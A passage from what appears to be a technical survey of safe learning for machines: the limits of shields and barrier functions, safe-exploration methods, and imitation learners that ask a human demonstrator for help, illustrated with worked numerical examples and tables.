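A shield's guarantee covers only the dangers in its model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to compute a shield, the shield wins if something happens that the model rules out. If the tank's inlet delivered 5 litres a second, a rate the model rules out, the tank could overflow even though the proof was correct.

Even a small error can make a barrier function fail. Suppose the cart's map places the edge 30 centimetres too far away. The cart starts 2 metres from the edge on the map, and the learner keeps commanding 1.5 metres per second towards it. The filter slows the cart as it should, but the cart reaches the real edge after about 3.8 seconds, while the map still shows 30 centimetres to spare. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting 30 centimetres from h, but only if they know that the map can be wrong by that much.

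Other guarantees have similar gaps. The braking filter of Römer and colleagues needs limits on how fast objects can move and how large the sensors' measurement errors can be. Ahmed and colleagues assume that no new obstacle hides the goal from the camera. Krasowski and colleagues add that proofs for vehicles often exclude collisions that other road users make unavoidable, which may assign blame fairly but does not prevent damage to the car.

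A human supervisor can veto an action because of a danger that nobody wrote down, such as a child running after a ball, and a blocker can learn from that veto. But a learned blocker needs enough examples and cannot prove that the machine is safe. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest using the smaller of two margins, one that engineers specify and one that the system learns, so that either can restrict the machine. They have not tested this. The combination would catch more dangers than either margin alone, but it would also intervene unnecessarily more often and would still miss a hazard absent from both the rules and the data.

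## Safe exploration and asking for help

Shields and blockers depend on someone having identified the dangerous states, but sometimes nobody knows in advance which ones they are. A learner can then explore outwards from states it knows to be safe, and ask a human what to do when it has no evidence of its own. Researchers have proved safety guarantees for both approaches, under assumptions that real tasks only partly meet.

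### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off. Most exploration algorithms lack such safeguards. Their guarantees assume that the machine can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually undo every mistake, but a crashed helicopter can't return to flight.

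Moldovan and Abbeel instead define safety by the probability that a machine can return to its starting state. A policy is safe at level δ if this probability is at least δ when someone recalls the machine at a random moment. The probability accounts for uncertainty about the machine's surroundings. Suppose a rover can drive into a valley with two exits, one of which is blocked, and either is equally likely to be the blocked one. A way out exists, but a rover that has to commit to one exit has only a 50% chance of returning.

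Under this definition, danger depends partly on how often the machine visits a state, so a list of safe states is not enough. A small risk may be acceptable once but ruinous if repeated. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that a computer can run quickly, although it rejects some safe policies.

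This was tested on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon drove into a crater and got stuck. Some caution therefore made exploration more productive as well as safer. But the most productive setting accepted up to a 30% chance of losing the rover, and allowing no chance of loss made exploration impossible. If losing the machine even once is unacceptable, only the more cautious, slower settings in this table are useful.

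### Expanding a set of safe states

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) check separately whether a state is safe and whether the machine can get back from it. Their SafeMDP algorithm assumes that engineers know where each action leads but not which states are safe. The machine can measure a safety value r(s) in the states it visits, and this value must never fall below a threshold h.

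A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to give each state a range of likely values. The bottom of this range is l(s). The value can change by at most L per unit of distance, so a new state s counts as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two states. The machine may enter s only if it can also reach it in one step from the safe set and return through states that count as safe.

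Suppose a cart weighing 100 kg explores six squares of soft ground, starting at A.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| F | E | D |

The load the ground can bear changes by at most 30 kg from one square to the next, and each reading can be wrong by 10 kg. The cart can roll from A into F, a pit it can't climb out of. A wall separates F from E.

The reading at A is 160 kg, so A can bear at least 150 kg. B, one square away, is guaranteed to bear at least 120 kg, so the cart may enter it. C and E, two squares away, are guaranteed to bear only 90 kg, so the cart can't enter them yet. The reading at B is 150 kg, so B can bear at least 140 kg, which raises the guarantee for C and E to 110 kg. The cart then enters both and reads 130 kg at C and 120 kg at E.

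| Square | Load it must be able to bear | Way back to A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 kg | Directly | Enter |
| C | 110 kg | Through B | Enter |
| E | 110 kg | Through B | Enter |
| D | 90 kg | Through C or E | Stay out |
| F | 120 kg | None | Stay out |

D may be firm, but the best evidence, from C, only guarantees that it can support 120 − 30 = 90 kg. F would easily support the cart, but the cart would never leave it.

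SafeMDP takes its next measurement at the state it is least certain about, among those where a good reading could enlarge the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the engineers choose, the machine never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could have shown to be safe, up to a chosen accuracy.

In a simulation on 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, the algorithm explored over 80% of the area that the rover could reach safely, without attempting an unsafe move. A version that didn't check whether the rover could get back got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the limit on slopes, and it crossed the rim of a crater. However, the team used narrower error margins than the theorem requires, because the full margins make the rover very conservative, and they tuned the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration.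 The simulation therefore shows that the idea can work on one map, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

The method depends on safety changing gradually. A cart can't use the firmness of the ground to predict a cliff edge, because the last square before the drop is as firm as any other. It could use its distance to the edge if it has a sensor that can measure it. An imitation learner could take its first safe states from the demonstrations, but in many tasks the machine has no sensor that measures how close it is to disaster, and the only evidence is a person's opinion about what to do.

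### The chance of catastrophe as the thing to minimise

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) explains why a learner sometimes needs outside help. Suppose the learner has two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing it has seen distinguishes them, and it cannot undo its choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without prior knowledge or outside help.

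Their work builds on the model that Plaut and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step t, the learner sees an input x_t, which describes its situation, and either acts or asks a demonstrator, whom they call a mentor. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if action y is taken in situation x. The learner's regret over T steps is

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π*(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

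where π* is the demonstrator's policy, y_t is the action the machine carries out, and ∏ means multiplying over all the steps. This is how much likelier a catastrophe is under the learner's actions than under the demonstrator's in the same situations.

The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer. This is much stricter than the no-regret property behind DAgger, which concerns only average regret. The learner can achieve the stricter goal because it knows the planned length of the run and can be more careful in longer ones. It never sees μ, since in practice people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

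To make any use of past answers, the learner needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

|μ_t(x, π*(x)) − μ_t(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the extra danger, in situation x, of taking the demonstrator's action for another situation, x′, instead of the one for x. The assumption is that this danger is small when the two situations are similar. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same response. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart.

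### Why rare questions can fail

Even with local generalisation, a learner that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a worst case in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other adds a risk that rises from zero at the section's ends to L/(2f) in its middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer in one section doesn't help the learner choose in any other.

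Take a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never contain a question, and in those the learner can only guess. It guesses wrong about half the time, and each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The expected number of catastrophes, if the run could continue after each one, would be at least

1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 40,000 = 11.25.

The chance of avoiding all of them is at best about 1 in 77,000, although the demonstrator would have avoided them with certainty.

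The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With only 1,000 sections, the learner could ask about each one, and with a million, wrong actions would be so mild that the chance of a catastrophe would be only about 12%. For any learner whose share of questions shrinks towards zero, a suitable number of sections exists once the run is long enough, and the worst-case chance of catastrophe then approaches 100%.

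The theorem shows that a safety guarantee needs some limit on how complicated the demonstrator's policy can be, in addition to similar situations having similar risks. It doesn't show that every learner that rarely asks for help is bound to fail, because a demonstrator whose right answer flips unpredictably between thousands of neighbouring sections is not much like a person steering a cart.

### Asking when no suitable example is close

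One such limit is a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the allowed policies can produce every combination of two actions. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. In the worst case above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues also require either that the situations don't cluster too tightly or that the policies meet a stricter limit, which works for any sequence of situations.

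With these conditions, the algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Keep a list of candidate policies, each with a weight.
2. At each step, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Among the stored situations for which the demonstrator chose that same action, find the one most similar to the present situation.
4. If the distance to it is greater than a threshold r, or no such situation exists, ask. The machine carries out the demonstrator's action and stores the situation with the answer.
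5. Otherwise, carry out the proposed action.
6. On a small random share of steps, ask in any case, and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.

The comparison in step 3 uses only examples with the same action. If the cart proposes to turn left, a nearby example in which the demonstrator turned right is no evidence that turning left is safe.

This limits the damage from a single mistake. The learner acts alone only if the demonstrator chose the same action in some situation x′ within distance r of the current one. By local generalisation, the action is then at most L · r more dangerous in the current situation than the demonstrator's own choice. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the total extra risk is at most that number times L · r.

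A smaller r makes each mistake safer but requires more questions, particularly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. If each number ranges from 0 to 1 and r is 0.1, covering the possibilities takes on the order of 10 examples with one number and 10 billion with ten.

For situations described by n numbers, the 2024 bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The 2025 paper's more general proof gives the exponents (2n+1)/(2n+2) and −1/(2n+2). The table shows these powers for T = 1,000,000 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

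| Version | Numbers describing a situation | Questions | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2024 | 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2025 | 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

When ten numbers describe the situation, the human answers on more than half of the steps and the guarantee is still very weak, unless the missing constants are small. With 100 numbers, the 2024 bound would allow more than 900,000 questions. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, although a good description of the scene might need far fewer.

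Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and no existing method can do that. The ensembles and image comparisons in handover systems are imperfect substitutes, and the proof doesn't cover their errors. The algorithm also starts with no examples. Imitation learners usually have an initial set of demonstrations, which could considerably reduce the number of questions.

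### Doing the task as well as avoiding disaster

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may do nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also compares the rewards the learner collects with those the demonstrator would have collected from the same starting point. The environment never resets, and the learner may be unable to return from some states. Some earlier theory evaluated learners only on the states they had reached. A learner that had already ruined everything could therefore count as a success, because its actions no longer made any difference.

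Plaut and colleagues show that if an algorithm keeps the sum of its extra risks below R in every environment their model allows, it loses at most (T + 1) · R in total reward, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Since R approaches zero as runs get longer, so does the average loss per step. The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. The first is how much worse the learner's states are than the demonstrator's, assuming the demonstrator's actions in both. The second is how much worse the learner's actions are than the demonstrator's in the states the learner reaches.

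This appears to be the first such guarantee for a learner with unlimited possible states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. In principle, a learner can become competent and largely independent without first making the mistakes it must avoid. But the number of questions grows as before, so the result is most informative for problems with very few dimensions.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

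Another line of work has the learner consider many explanations of what it has seen, instead of relying on measures of similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a reinforcement learner that weights each possible model of the world by how well it fits the evidence. The learner takes the most plausible models until they cover a share β of the total weight, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If every plan could lead to zero reward, or if the demonstrator seems likely to do sufficiently better, the learner lets the demonstrator act.

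Suppose some event has never happened, such as a cart going over an edge. One possible model matches the real world until the event first happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, the model and the truth make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the model more than against the truth. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore continues to account for the model and avoids the event. If the model had a weight w at the start, the chance that a learner with pessimism β ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w. For w = 0.001, keeping this bound to 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999.

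This works even if engineers never describe the event or think of it. However, the argument applies equally to harmless events that have never happened, so the learner leaves most new things to the demonstrator. The method also requires more computation than any real computer could do, except with very simple sets of models.

### An imitator that defers when its models disagree

This pessimistic agent pursues rewards, so it can depart from the demonstrator's habits when another action brings more reward. Cohen and colleagues adapted the idea to pure imitation in 2022. Their learner keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the demonstrator acts with the remaining probability.

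Suppose three models of a driver are still plausible.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The learner turns left by itself with probability 0.1 and goes straight with probability 0.3. It never turns right by itself, because it can't rule out that the driver never turns right. The driver decides with the remaining probability of 0.6.

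If one of the plausible models is correct, the lowest probability for an action a can't exceed the driver's true probability, π*(a). Let q be the chance of deferring. The total probability of the action is then

lowest(a) + q · π*(a) ≤ (1 + q) · π*(a).

No action becomes more than 1 + q times as likely as it would have been with the driver in control throughout, where q is the probability that the learner asks for help. As answers accumulate, the plausible models' predictions become more similar and q falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of q³ is finite even over an infinite run, so the learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.

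They also prove that events the demonstrator would have made extremely unlikely stay unlikely under the imitator. This bound is very loose. With two actions, an initial weight of 0.1 on the correct model, a fairly strict setting for which models count as plausible (α = 0.001) and only 100 steps, it constrains only events that would have a probability below about 10^(−74,000) under the demonstrator. In practice, it is useful mainly for ruling out things the demonstrator would never do. The protection also fails if the correct model ever drops out of the plausible set, which has at most a 1% chance of happening with these settings.

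One test of the imitator used a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

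That is about 1.5% of steps. But no client needed a recommendation on most steps, so the learner asked on about 4% of the steps where it had a decision to make. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was set up so that the correct model was among the half million.

The theorems make the same assumption, that some program in the set matches the human exactly, which is almost certainly false for a real person. No program in the set will exactly match how a tired pilot steers, for example. Cohen and colleagues hope that a close match would be enough, but they don't prove it. Their results about events also require the world to respond the same way whether the human or the machine acts, which would fail if a client resented getting advice from a machine.

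Later work on language models gives another reason to use the lowest probability instead of an average. Developers often train these models for reward while penalising them for departing from a model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can be weak in new situations, because a good imitator must still give some probability to things that people would never do. If the three driver models have equal weight, their average gives "right" a probability of 0.2. A program that always turned right would then receive a penalty of only log 5, or about 1.6, even if the real driver would never turn right.

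They found evidence of this weakness when they trained a program for reward with Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitator. The result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help as a safer reference, but this is untested because nobody can yet compute one for a realistic task.

### Why the human's answer has to take effect

In both schemes, the demonstrator's answer controls the machine when the learner lacks evidence that an action is safe, which doesn't happen in label-only supervision. Suppose a cart meets 20 unfamiliar situations during training, and its own choice has an independent 5% chance of destroying it each time. If the supervisor's answers are used only as labels, the chance of losing the cart is about 64%, even if every answer is right. When the answers control the cart instead, the risk in those situations is the same as if the human were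 driving.

The proofs also fail without this control. In an unfamiliar situation, no stored example is within distance r, so local generalisation sets no useful limit on the danger of the learner's choice. For the driver models, the learner would have to divide the remaining probability of 0.6 among the actions. Scaling up the minimums to add up to 1 would make it go straight 75% of the time, although none of the models gives that action more than 40%. If the models disagreed completely, every minimum would be zero and scaling would be impossible.

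Plaut and colleagues leave a small role for label-only supervision. In their 2025 algorithm, the human's answers to random questions in familiar situations only train the learner, and the machine carries out the learner's own action. This is acceptable because a similar example already limits the danger to L · r, but the human has to be able to act when the learner has no such example.

The theory also assumes that the human's answer arrives before anything else happens. As with takeover, this assumption is easiest to meet when the machine can pause, such as a program that drafts an email and waits for the answer before sending it.

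### Learners that ask too late

Practical tests suggest that recognising when to ask for help is the harder problem. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun, a platform game where the player has to reach a coin. The player learned by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the tests the coin could be anywhere, and the player tended to jump over it and keep running right.

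The team let the player ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. A second program, trained on the new levels, then chose the action for it. Asking for help improved the results over 1,000 levels with all five measures of uncertainty. But the player asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

Asking at random moments did significantly better than any of these measures. It also did about as well as a detector of unusual images, probably because the random questions came early enough to change the player's route. But like DAgger's random mixing, it would protect poorly against a catastrophe, because a learner that asks on a random 10% of steps will face nine out of ten dangerous moments without help.

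Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the player should ask for help. The program given the game's images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the player's internal representation of the images asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges. The player had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running to the right had always been enough.

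SafeDAgger's classifier has the same weakness, because it also relies on the learner's own image processing. In the theory, a small distance between two situations is therefore no evidence of safety if the representation leaves out the dangerous detail. An imitation learner can also ignore details that never mattered in its examples, although this player learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, and missing a coin is harmless.

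*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of tests of how well a learner decides when to hand control to an expert. The learner has no contact with experts during training and must then cope with new conditions. Because the experts are simulated, the tests can compare rules for when to ask for help but can't show whether a person would answer correctly and in time.
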